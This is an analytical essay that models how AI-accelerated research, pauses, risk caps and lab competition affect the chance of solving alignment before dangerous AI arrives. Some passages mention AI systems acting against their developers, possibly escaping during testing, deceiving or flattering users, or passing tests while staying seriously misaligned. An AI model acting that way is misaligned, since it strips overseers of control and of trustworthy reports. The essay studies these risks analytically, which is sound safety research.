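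However, alignment is now late by six months instead of five years, so a much shorter pause would close the gap. In the memoryless example with both hazards doubled, a one-month pause adds 1.1 percentage points to the chance of success, up from 0.56. A pause would have these effects only if alignment researchers kept their AI tools during it.

### Alignment work that also speeds up capability research

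If a project raises a by 20% and m by 5%, the hazards become 0.12 and 0.21, and the chance of success rises from 33% to 36%. If it raises m by 30% instead of 5%, the chance falls to 32%. The project improves the chance of success only if a rises by a larger percentage than m.

Since these are percentages, side effects matter less if the alignment field is small. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a rough idea of the proportions at one company. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. Suppose progress is proportional to computing power, and the company adds one unit of work to every 100 it already does. If that unit counts fully towards both safety and capabilities, it raises safety work by 17% and capability work by 1%. Anthropic says it counted work that advanced both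 equally as capability work, so the 6% leaves out projects of this kind.

But research results differ far more in value than units of computing power do. A training method that laboratories adopt because it improves their products could speed up capability research everywhere while contributing little to alignment. More capable systems can also speed up the next round of capability research, so the eventual increase in m may be larger than the initial one.

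### Steps that take a fixed amount of time

The odds stay the same only if everything speeds up. Some steps take about as long however fast the research goes, such as setting up a government inspectorate or running a safety test that follows a system through a year of use. Suppose a solution to alignment is useful only after a one-year review. The chance of success is then a/(a + m) × exp(−m), because the deadline must also not arrive during the review. Capability research can have fixed steps too, such as a year spent building a data centre before anyone can train the dangerous system.

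| Steps that take a fixed year | Present pace | Both twice as fast | Both ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Review of the alignment solution | 27% | 22% | 5% |
| Construction before the deadline | 40% | 45% | 75% |
| Both | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A speed-up shared by alignment and capability research favours whichever has less waiting to do. With a tenfold speed-up, moving the one-year wait from alignment to capability research raises the chance of success from 5% to 75%.

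Human review already limits the pace at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude, the company's AI model, writes more of the code, checking it has become the slowest step. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same,

**overall speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s)**

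*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI makes engineering at Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives that result if engineering accounts for about 35% of the time. The company could speed up code review by hiring more reviewers, but it couldn't shorten a year-long trial that way.

### When most of the work comes in the last year

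If AI keeps improving, research productivity could grow a great deal before the deadline. If it doubled every year for five years, researchers who did 1 unit of work in the first year would do 2, 4, 8 and 16 units in the following years, for a total of 31. They would do 52% of the work in the final year and 3% in the first.

To compare this with steady productivity, suppose the 31 units give a 39% chance of meeting a fixed 5-year deadline, the same chance that five ordinary years gave in the memoryless model.

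| Change of plan | Steady productivity | Productivity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 39% |
| No alignment work in the first year | 33% | 38% |
| No alignment work in the last year | 33% | 21% |
| One-year pause in capability research now | 45% | 40% |
| One-year pause just before the deadline | 45% | 53% |

The two pauses differ because AI progress makes the researchers more productive. A pause now adds a year of work with today's tools, or 1 unit. A pause just before the deadline adds a year with the best tools, or 16 units, even if those tools stop improving during the pause. If the tools kept improving at the same rate, the chance would be 64%. Many alignment experiments also need a capable model to study, which is another reason to prefer the late pause. So Amodei's hope that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk is more plausible if those years come late.

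The deadline is also more likely to arrive before a late pause can start. If the deadline is random and 5 years away on average, there is a 55% chance that it comes before the fifth year begins. A late pause would also require laboratories to stop when their systems were most valuable to them.

Early work can be worth more than its small contribution in the table suggests, because the table covers only work that contributes directly to the solution. Suppose researchers spend the whole first year on tools, and this makes alignment research 10% more productive in each of the other four years. They lose 1 unit and gain 3, so the chance of success rises from 39% to 41%. The tools would be worth building if they raised later productivity by more than 3.3%. But they must help alignment in particular, because a tool that speeds up all AI research also brings the deadline forward.

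Early work also matters if part of the research takes a fixed number of years. With a five-year deadline, a three-year trial has to start within the first two years, however productive researchers become in the fifth.

### How much AI speeds up capability research

Anthropic's most detailed figures on its own use of AI come from an index it published in September 2026. In the index, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. The company produced these figures from its own records, including Slack messages. They measure who does the work, and a task that AI leads doesn't necessarily get done much faster.

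Companies have also asked their staff how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one such survey from an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' wording and lack of detail, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

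METR then examined the company's internal data itself and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in November by Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the company's use of AI in its research was responsible. This is better evidence than a staff survey, but Anthropic supplied the data and redacted parts of the report, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. Progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research (his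 full reply is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models whether the acceleration will sustain itself. In its feedback loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps find still better algorithms. The strength of each link in the loop is the percentage by which its output grows when its input grows by 1%. The paper multiplies these strengths around the loop and adds the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If the total is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even without adding researchers or computing power.

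They estimate that this would happen if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. For the period since coding agents appeared, they put the increase at roughly 9% per point, based on how much AI reportedly speeds up engineers. That is below the threshold but has been rising. Even at 9%, a gain of about eight points on the index would double research productivity.

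If the deadline hazard has doubled along with Anthropic's progress on benchmarks, and alignment research has not sped up, the chance of success in the running example falls from 33% to 20%. If alignment research has also doubled in speed, the chance is still 33%.

### How much AI speeds up alignment research

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked in April whether AI could give alignment researchers the same kind of help it gives people developing new models. The company's most extensive evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August. They gave AI agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to trick a model into helping with something harmful. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48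 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. These methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen and worked on larger models. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

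This comparison does not measure how much faster alignment research now goes, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not direct. The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions, since measured performance fell in all ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

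In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours of automated work, the early version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

The agents could work so quickly because people had already built tests for each kind of misbehaviour, an example of early work raising later productivity. Without a test for a problem, the agents would have no way to tell whether their changes helped. Chen and colleagues also expect harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

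Existing tests can miss serious problems. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A system could therefore improve its test scores quickly without fixing such problems.

Anthropic's figures on computing power suggest that it does not favour capability research when it assigns work to AI. Safety received about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI, twice its 6% share of the computing power for all AI research. But the figures are self-reported, cover only one week, and measure the computing power used rather than the progress made. None of this evidence measures the speed-up of alignment and capability research in the same way, so it cannot show which has sped up more.

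### New solvers for old problems

AI can also change a hazard rate abruptly, as it may have done in mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points, lines and shapes. The hazard rate for resolving famous conjectures has historically been roughly 1% a year. If AI raised that to 10%, the chance of resolving one within five years would go from 5% to 39%. This could apply even to a conjecture that had been open for a century, because past human failures are weaker evidence about how hard a problem is for a new kind of solver than about how hard it is for humans.

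We can't tell from one success how large the jump is without knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. Cunningham and colleagues list it with coding among the tasks whose results are easy to check, and suggest that AI progress could accelerate much more on those tasks than on others.

### Whether alignment needs thinking that AI speeds up less

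Improvements to an algorithm are easy to check, since a researcher can measure whether a model trains faster. It is much harder to check whether a new account of how AI systems acquire goals is correct, or whether a system that behaves well in tests would still behave well when it could take over. If alignment depends mostly on work that is hard to check, AI could speed up capability research for years before it helped alignment research as much.

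Optimists reply that researchers can break much of alignment into problems they can test. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, points to "model organisms", which researchers deliberately make misbehave to practise detecting and correcting misbehaviour in models. Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. AI agents are well suited to this kind of trial and error. But according to Transformer, Hubinger also thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and nobody has yet seen how well today's methods would work for that.

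Another argument is that AI will help alignment research more than capability research. If capability research mostly needs more computing power, extra AI researchers won't speed it up much, while alignment may depend more on ideas. Cunningham and colleagues think a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back AI progress, and the agents in Anthropic's study needed only one chip for each attempt. The advantage would shrink if the harder alignment problems required long runs on large models. AI that was good at developing new concepts could also find ways to get more capability from the same chips.

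The chance of success therefore depends heavily on what share of alignment research AI can speed up. If AI made work that takes up half of the research time ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. If capability research doubled in speed, the chance of success in the running example would then fall from 33% to 31%. It would fall to 23% if the tenfold speed-up applied to only a fifth of the work.

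## Safety knowledge that lowers risk by degrees

In the models so far, researchers either solve alignment before the deadline or fail. But much safety work, such as a better test for deception, makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. To represent this, let S be the stock of safety knowledge, and suppose it multiplies the hazard of catastrophe by exp(−S). Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard, and no amount of knowledge reduces it to zero.

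Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total hazard H of 0.12, and

**probability of catastrophe = 1 − exp(−H)**

which here is about 11%. Halving the hazard always halves H, but its effect on the probability depends on how large H was. Suppose H would be 8 without any safety knowledge.

| Times researchers halve the hazard | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Fall from the latest halving |
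|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | over 99.9% | |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 2 points |
| 2 | 2 | 86% | 12 points |
| 3 | 1 | 63% | 23 points |
| 4 | 0.5 | 39% | 24 points |
| 5 | 0.25 | 22% | 17 points |
| 6 | 0.125 | 12% | 10 points |

The first halving barely helps, because a catastrophe would still be almost certain. The third and fourth help most. After that, each halving roughly halves the remaining risk, as a fixed amount of extra time does in the memoryless model. The chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore rises with S much as F(z) rises with z when people know roughly, but not exactly, how much work alignment needs. A small increase in S lowers the risk most when H is 1.

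### Gan's model of the takeoff period

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, included this kind of knowledge in a model of a frontier AI laboratory. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, C, goes from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end.

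The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, whatever it does. At full speed, half goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Capability then grows according to

**monthly gain in C = φ(C) × √(computing power used for capability research)**

where φ(C) is the productivity of research done with the current models. It rises tenfold over the takeoff period, because better models help to build their successors. Progress is therefore slow at first and very fast at the end. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only 3 more to cover the rest.

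Safety knowledge grows more steadily:

**monthly gain in S = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety's share of computing power ÷ 5%))**

The safety yield σ is 0.086, so a month of safety research at the usual 5% of computing power reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. Half of what a laboratory learns about safety at that share comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated computing power. The other half depends on computing power but has diminishing returns, so raising the share from 5% to 100% makes overall learning only 2.7 times as fast.

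Capability and knowledge together determine the danger:

**hazard = [h(C) + k(C) × monthly gain in C] × exp(−S)**

The term h(C) is the state hazard, the danger added by each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use. The longer such a system runs, the more chances it has to act against its developers. The term with k(C) is the step hazard, the danger added by each advance in capability, however long the advance takes. It represents the risk of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and assumes that the two hazards are equal at full speed.

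H is the total hazard over the whole period. Before counting the effect of safety knowledge, a laboratory that takes twice as long over every advance accumulates twice as much state hazard and the same step hazard. Slowing down lowers the risk only if the extra safety knowledge reduces H by more than the extra exposure increases it.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, which Gan interprets as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the probability would fall to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power does not grow. Gan sets the yield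 at 8.3% a month so that this pause lowers the probability from 75% to 40%.

The yield therefore restates the AI Futures Project's guess and is not evidence for it. Gan says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard, and calls the scenario's numbers judgments, not estimates. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who used the AI model Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code.

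In the running example, a month's delay removed at most 0.83% of the chance of failure. Gan's scenario is about ten times as optimistic. On its numbers, a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, a two-year pause of the same kind would lower it to 18%, and a three-year pause to 8%. Amodei could point to the first year as a large improvement, and Lifland could reply that 40% is still far from safe. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive, a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75% to 72%. The argument over a year or two therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured.

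### How a cap on risk brings back a finish line

Suppose a regulator caps the hazard at a fixed level. The AI Futures Project gives 1% a month for each company as an example. Gan's cap is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate the average wait for a catastrophe is 11 days.) That is about 57 times the cap, so researchers must halve it about 5.8 times. The time they need is at least

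**ln(unprotected hazard ÷ cap) ÷ fastest possible monthly gain in S**

With all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The AI Futures Project thinks a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late. A full-speed takeoff takes 18 months, which puts the deadline at 30 months. Safety research must therefore be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is only half as productive, no policy can satisfy both the cap and the deadline.

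So there is a work requirement again, but the regulator chose it. Halving the cap adds only one more halving of risk, or 2.9 months of research, so the requirement grows slowly as the cap gets stricter. Researchers who narrowly miss the cap by completing only five halvings still make the final model 32 times less dangerous, whereas falling just short of an all-or-nothing threshold gains nothing.

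A monthly cap can still allow a large total risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's cap for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. Policies that satisfy the cap can have a much lower total risk because the hazard may stay far below the cap for most of the period.

### Learning first, then catching up

The figure of 0.57 is based on safety research using every chip for 30 months, which leaves none for building the next models. Gan therefore looked for a policy that does both, and called it learn-then-replay.

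For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then computing power has quadrupled, and at every later stage the laboratory has four times as much as on the original schedule. Capability research therefore needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

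This policy meets both the cap and the deadline if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because step hazard doubles the danger in the final month at full pace, so the laboratory needs one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether some other policy would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for a full-speed takeoff at the assumed productivity. But customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If better evidence made a regulator sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough. The laboratory could then keep serving customers after the learning phase, and they would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, at the same 8% risk.

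These results are moderately robust to a slower takeoff. With a 36-month takeoff, the policy requires a productivity of only 0.59, but the five-year cost to customers rises to 43%.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that everything learned in the first year will still apply to much stronger models. If half of that knowledge became useless over the takeoff period, the policy would need research to be more productive than Gan assumed. Leike's doubts about current methods, which depend on people being able to understand what a model does, make this possibility worth taking seriously.

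### When to pause

The value of a short pause, measured in total hazard avoided per month, is

**monthly gain in S × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still**

This assumes that the laboratory continues along the same path at the same speed after the pause. At the start of Gan's takeoff period, a month of work at the usual safety share adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, and the remaining hazard is 1.39. The current model's hazard is only 0.002 a month, so the pause lowers total hazard by 0.117. This benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds. After month 15.9 the pause raises total hazard, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep running and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

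Early pauses therefore look better here than they did when AI progress made alignment researchers sixteen times as productive before the deadline. One reason is that some of the danger now comes before the end, so a late pause leaves the earlier months unprotected. Another is that Gan's basic scenario keeps the safety yield constant. If the yield triples over the takeoff period, a 12-month pause still reduces risk most when it begins at the start. If half the knowledge also goes stale, the best time to begin is month 9.2, but waiting until then increases the risk reduction only from 44.8 to 47.9 percentage points.

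### When delay raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which stretches Gan's takeoff from 18 months to 30, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring laboratories to do their research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the resulting delay comes late in the takeoff.

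A risk cap can also backfire. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the cap falls 25 months behind. The probability of catastrophe then rises by 6.6 percentage points, even though the laboratory stays under the cap every month.

Delay can increase risk even when safety research works. In a companion paper on competition between laboratories, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan considers a case with no step hazard, a constant safety yield and a state hazard that is the same at every level of capability. Safety knowledge then depends only on the date, so going slower adds months of danger without making any given month safer. With a state hazard of 5% a month and Gan's yield, an 18-month takeoff has a 37% risk and a 30-month takeoff has a 42% risk.

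That case depends on all of its assumptions, including that more capable systems are no more dangerous. If they are more dangerous, going slower gives researchers more time before the worst ones arrive. It also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because highly capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, finishing early would not avoid it.

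*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. In its simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology, which passes through the same levels in the same order at any speed. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level and so lowers the total risk. If technology never becomes safe enough for the hazard to fall towards zero, however, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping at today's level also makes a catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly hazard eventually causes one if it never falls.

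In a second model, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, but society also grows richer and gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard can therefore rise and later fall, which is another reason to get through the dangerous period quickly.

The argument holds only if safety advances with the rest of technology. In one example, the hazard equals A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and dividing by (1 + t)² represents safety measures that improve with time alone. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the chance of never having a catastrophe is 14%. If A grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the chance is zero, because the safety measures improve too slowly relative to technology.

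This is close to the main disagreement about slowing AI. In Gan's basic scenario, safety knowledge comes from months of research, so a delay gives researchers time to learn. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing but describe an argument for it that takes the opposite view, that alignment research advances mainly when capability does, because researchers need better models to study and to work with. If S depended only on capability, slowing down would leave every system as well protected as before but keep it in use for longer.

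In Gan's equation, making the same advance twice as fast doubles the monthly step hazard but halves the number of months, so the total step hazard stays the same. If the monthly hazard rose with the square of the speed, it would quadruple and the total would double. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this kind of risk in a passage reproduced in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post about the paper. They conclude that there may then be a best speed, but that it is greater than zero as long as existing technology carries any state hazard. The abstract of the Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) version adds that this speed "may easily be high".

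The same assumption affects what happens after a pause. In Gan's model, a laboratory that pauses for a year at the start and learns nothing still lowers the risk by 4.7 points. Its computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. If faster advances are disproportionately dangerous, the rush after the pause could raise the risk. This is one form of the worry that a pause builds an "overhang" of unused computing power.

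### Waiting to launch a finished system

A simpler set of models treats all the danger from AI as coming from one decision, the launch of a superintelligent system. Waiting allows the system to become safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits Damon Binder with a minimal model of this choice from 2021. In this model, the best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly hazard of waiting. Before then, the growth rate is higher than the hazard, so it is better to wait.

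How long to wait depends on which dangers of waiting are counted. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and research lowers it at a rate of 10% a year. Someone who counts only the risk of human extinction from other causes, at 0.1% a year, should wait about 39 years, until the launch risk is 1%. Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and so face a yearly risk of death of roughly 2.5%. They should wait only about nine years and accept a launch risk of about 20%, provided that a successful launch would let them live far longer.

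In Bostrom's calculations, it is worth waiting longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a short wait sufficient and very slow progress makes most waits pointless.

Bostrom also expects safety progress to speed up sharply once researchers have a system with human-level general intelligence to study. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. In many of the settings he tried, it is best to build the system quickly and then pause before deploying it, which is almost the reverse of learn-then-replay.

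This difference arises partly from the timing of the safety gains and partly from which stages each model treats as dangerous. In Bostrom's model, a laboratory can build the system and study it under controlled conditions, and the risk of an AI catastrophe comes at launch. In Gan's, both training the system and each month of having it are dangerous. Anyone who thinks a very capable AI might escape during testing has a reason to want most of the safety research done before that AI exists.

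### A requirement that moves

Gan's final model needs a fixed number of halvings, but developers also have to manage every system before it. In Carlsmith's 2025 picture of the problem, developers can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, and this safety range must stay ahead of the capability frontier, the level that AI has actually reached. There is no single finish line, because the safety knowledge developers need rises as the frontier advances.

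In Gan's equations, the required safety knowledge can grow quickly if "safe" means that state hazard stays below the cap. The first model in the takeoff period has a state hazard of about a twentieth of the cap, so it needs no extra safety knowledge. Halfway up the capability scale, the unprotected hazard is about four times the cap, so researchers need to halve it twice. At the end of the scale, they need 5.8 halvings.

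A full-speed laboratory covers the second half of the scale in 3 months, but safety researchers would need 11 months to complete the extra halvings, even if they had every chip. They can keep up only if they build a lead beforehand or the laboratory slows down near the end. At full speed, the total hazard passes the cap after 13.1 months, when the laboratory is less than halfway up the scale.

In this picture, a field can make good progress and still fall further behind, because the knowledge the newest system requires can grow faster than the knowledge researchers have. Counting solved problems would not reveal this widening gap. Gan's requirement stops at 5.8 halvings only because the model stops at AI that outperforms top experts. If capability keeps rising after that, the requirement may keep rising too.

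### What changes in the finish-line results

With a fixed finish line, a later deadline was always better if effort stayed the same. That is no longer true once systems are dangerous before the deadline. A delay then helps only if it produces enough safety knowledge to offset the additional exposure. Whether it does depends on when the delay comes and how productive the research is.

Spreading the danger over time also changes the value of finishing first. In the finish-line models, the only danger comes at the deadline, so finding a result a year before rivals matters only if the deadline falls within that year. If the hazard is instead 1% a month and the result halves it, having the result a year early lowers the risk over that year from 11% to 6%, even if rivals would have found it well before the final deadline. Research that produces safety knowledge sooner is therefore less likely to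 be redundant than the finish-line models imply, provided that developers use it immediately.

In those models, speeding up capability and safety research equally left the chance of success unchanged. In Gan's model, doubling the speed of both gives every system the same protection as before but halves the time the laboratory spends with each one. State hazard falls by half, step hazard stays the same, and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75% to 65%. Speeding up capability research alone would shorten the exposure in the same way but leave safety research less time to build protection.

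## How competition for a prize sets the deadline

The deadline depends on how fast laboratories do capability research, which in turn depends on what they expect to win and how many rivals they have. We can therefore use economists' results about competition to derive the date that earlier sections took as given.

Suppose several identical laboratories compete for a prize V. One of them works at a pace that gives it a yearly hazard h of making the discovery. Its rivals' combined hazard is R, and everyone discounts the future at an interest rate r. The value today of the prize that this laboratory can expect is

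**V × h/(h + R + r)**

This has the same form as the chance that alignment comes before a random deadline, with rivals and discounting in the deadline's place.

The effect of an extra rival depends on when the laboratory pays for its research. In Loury's model it pays once, at the start. A new rival lowers the prize it can expect but leaves the bill the same, so it buys less research. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed this one assumption. Their firm pays a yearly cost x until somebody makes the discovery, so that taking part in the race is worth

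**W = (Vh − x)/(h + R + r)**

A new rival now reduces a laboratory's expected spending as well, because the race will end sooner. A laboratory that succeeds today collects V but gives up its place in the race, which is worth W, so it gains V − W. More rivals reduce W and so increase this gain, and the laboratory speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the expected return.

### One laboratory, two and five

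Suppose the prize is $100 million, the interest rate is 5%, and a laboratory working at hazard h spends $500 million × h² a year. A hazard of 10% a year then costs $5 million a year, and doubling the hazard quadruples the cost. A laboratory does best by choosing h = (100 − W)/1000, where W is the value of its place in the race in millions of dollars. For a lone laboratory that value is $38 million, so it chooses a hazard of 6.2% a year. With five laboratories, each place is worth only $10 million, and each laboratory chooses 9%.

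The table compares this with Loury's version, where the one-off cost is $3,236 million × h². At that cost, a lone laboratory works at the same pace in both versions.

| Laboratories | Loury: one-off spending by each | Years to discovery | Lee and Wilde: yearly spending by each | Years to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.4 million | 16.2 | $1.9 million | 16.2 |
| 2 | $11.4 million | 8.4 | $2.9 million | 6.5 |
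| 5 | $6.9 million | 4.3 | $4.1 million | 2.2 |

In both versions, discovery comes sooner when more laboratories compete. In Loury's version, each laboratory slows down as rivals join, but not by enough to offset the added competitors. Reinganum found Lee and Wilde's assumption more reasonable, since a firm that has lost a patent race can stop spending. AI laboratories have both kinds of cost, since they cannot recover what they have spent on a data centre but can cancel the next training run.

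Suppose this discovery is the system that needs alignment, and alignment takes 10 years on average. With one laboratory, alignment is finished before the system 62% of the time. In Lee and Wilde's version of the model, the chance falls to 39% with two laboratories and 18% with five. On Loury's assumption, it is 30% with five.

Now suppose the five laboratories agree to maximise their joint profit. When one of them succeeds, the group gives up the value of continuing the race, which is $64 million, so it has much less reason to hurry than any member would alone. Discovery takes 5.6 years on average, and alignment comes first 36% of the time. Racing would reduce the laboratories' combined profit to $49 million, and this waste would occur even if the discovery were perfectly safe.

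The five coordinating laboratories are still much faster than a single one. Each laboratory's costs rise with the square of its pace, so spreading the work over five is cheaper than pushing one hard. An agreement among existing companies would therefore delay the deadline less than having only one company would.

Loury also found that too many firms enter a race. If opening a laboratory costs $5 million in the Lee and Wilde example, nine will open, and discovery takes 1.2 years. After paying to enter, the nine earn less than $5 million between them. Three coordinating laboratories would maximise joint profit at about $42 million, but discovery would take 7.7 years.

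### What second place is worth

In these examples, the winner gets the whole prize. Reinganum also allowed a reward for imitators, and proved that raising the imitators' reward makes every firm work more slowly at every date before Doomsday, while raising the innovator's reward makes every firm work faster. The next table shows different ways to divide the $100 million among five laboratories.

| Division of the prize | Years to discovery | Chance that alignment comes first |
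|---|---|---|
| All to the winner | 2.2 | 18% |
| $60 million to the winner, $10 million to each of the others | 4.2 | 30% |
| $20 million to each | 19.3 | 66% |
| Five laboratories coordinating, any division | 5.6 | 36% |

When five laboratories share the benefit equally, discovery takes longer than they would like, because each pays for its own research but receives only a fifth of the benefit. More competition can therefore delay discovery slightly. Two laboratories with equal shares would make it a little sooner, in 18.2 years. No laboratory stops research altogether, because, as Reinganum pointed out, a firm cannot rely on a rival to succeed if there is some chance that none will.

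Competition in AI lies somewhere between these cases. Several companies sell rival models, and customers can switch when a better one appears. So the purest patent-race model probably overstates how hard laboratories push.

But a laboratory in second place differs from Reinganum's imitators, who receive their reward immediately and for free. It must finish building its own system, so it continues its research after the first laboratory has succeeded. If that system is also dangerous, revenue for runners-up postpones the first deadline but also funds the research that leads to the second and third.

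### Three laboratories that share the danger

In the patent race, the competitors don't care what happens after the discovery. Gan's paper on competition adds a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's business, whichever one caused it. Three laboratories go through the takeoff period described in the previous section. Each chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research, with safety research fixed at 5%. If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth the same amount, and one also wins commercial leadership, worth three times that amount, so the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser.

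A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to lead, but not certain to. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a laboratory a full year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of leading, compared with one in three if all three were level.

If one of these laboratories arrives a month later, it loses 0.25% of its expected earnings to discounting and another 2.5% to lower odds of leadership. The delay also lowers the total hazard, but only a third of the industry's hazard comes from this laboratory, so a delay that would cut the total by 0.03 if all three made it cuts it by only 0.01 if one does. The laboratory therefore delays only if the same delay by all three would lower total hazard by at least about 0.083, three times 2.75%. If the three laboratories decide together, the delay doesn't change anyone's odds of leadership, so a reduction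 of 0.0025 is enough.

| What the laboratories take into account | Reduction in total hazard needed for a month's delay | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the prize, and a third of the hazard | 0.083 | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and all the hazard from their own research | 0.0275 | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and a third of the hazard | 0.0075 | 55 months | 12% |
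| A common rule chosen for their joint benefit | 0.0025 | 69 months | 6% |

If these dates are deadlines for the running example, alignment has a 14% chance of meeting the racing deadline and a 44% chance of meeting the deadline under the common rule. With four stages of research, the chances fall to 0.3% and 20%.

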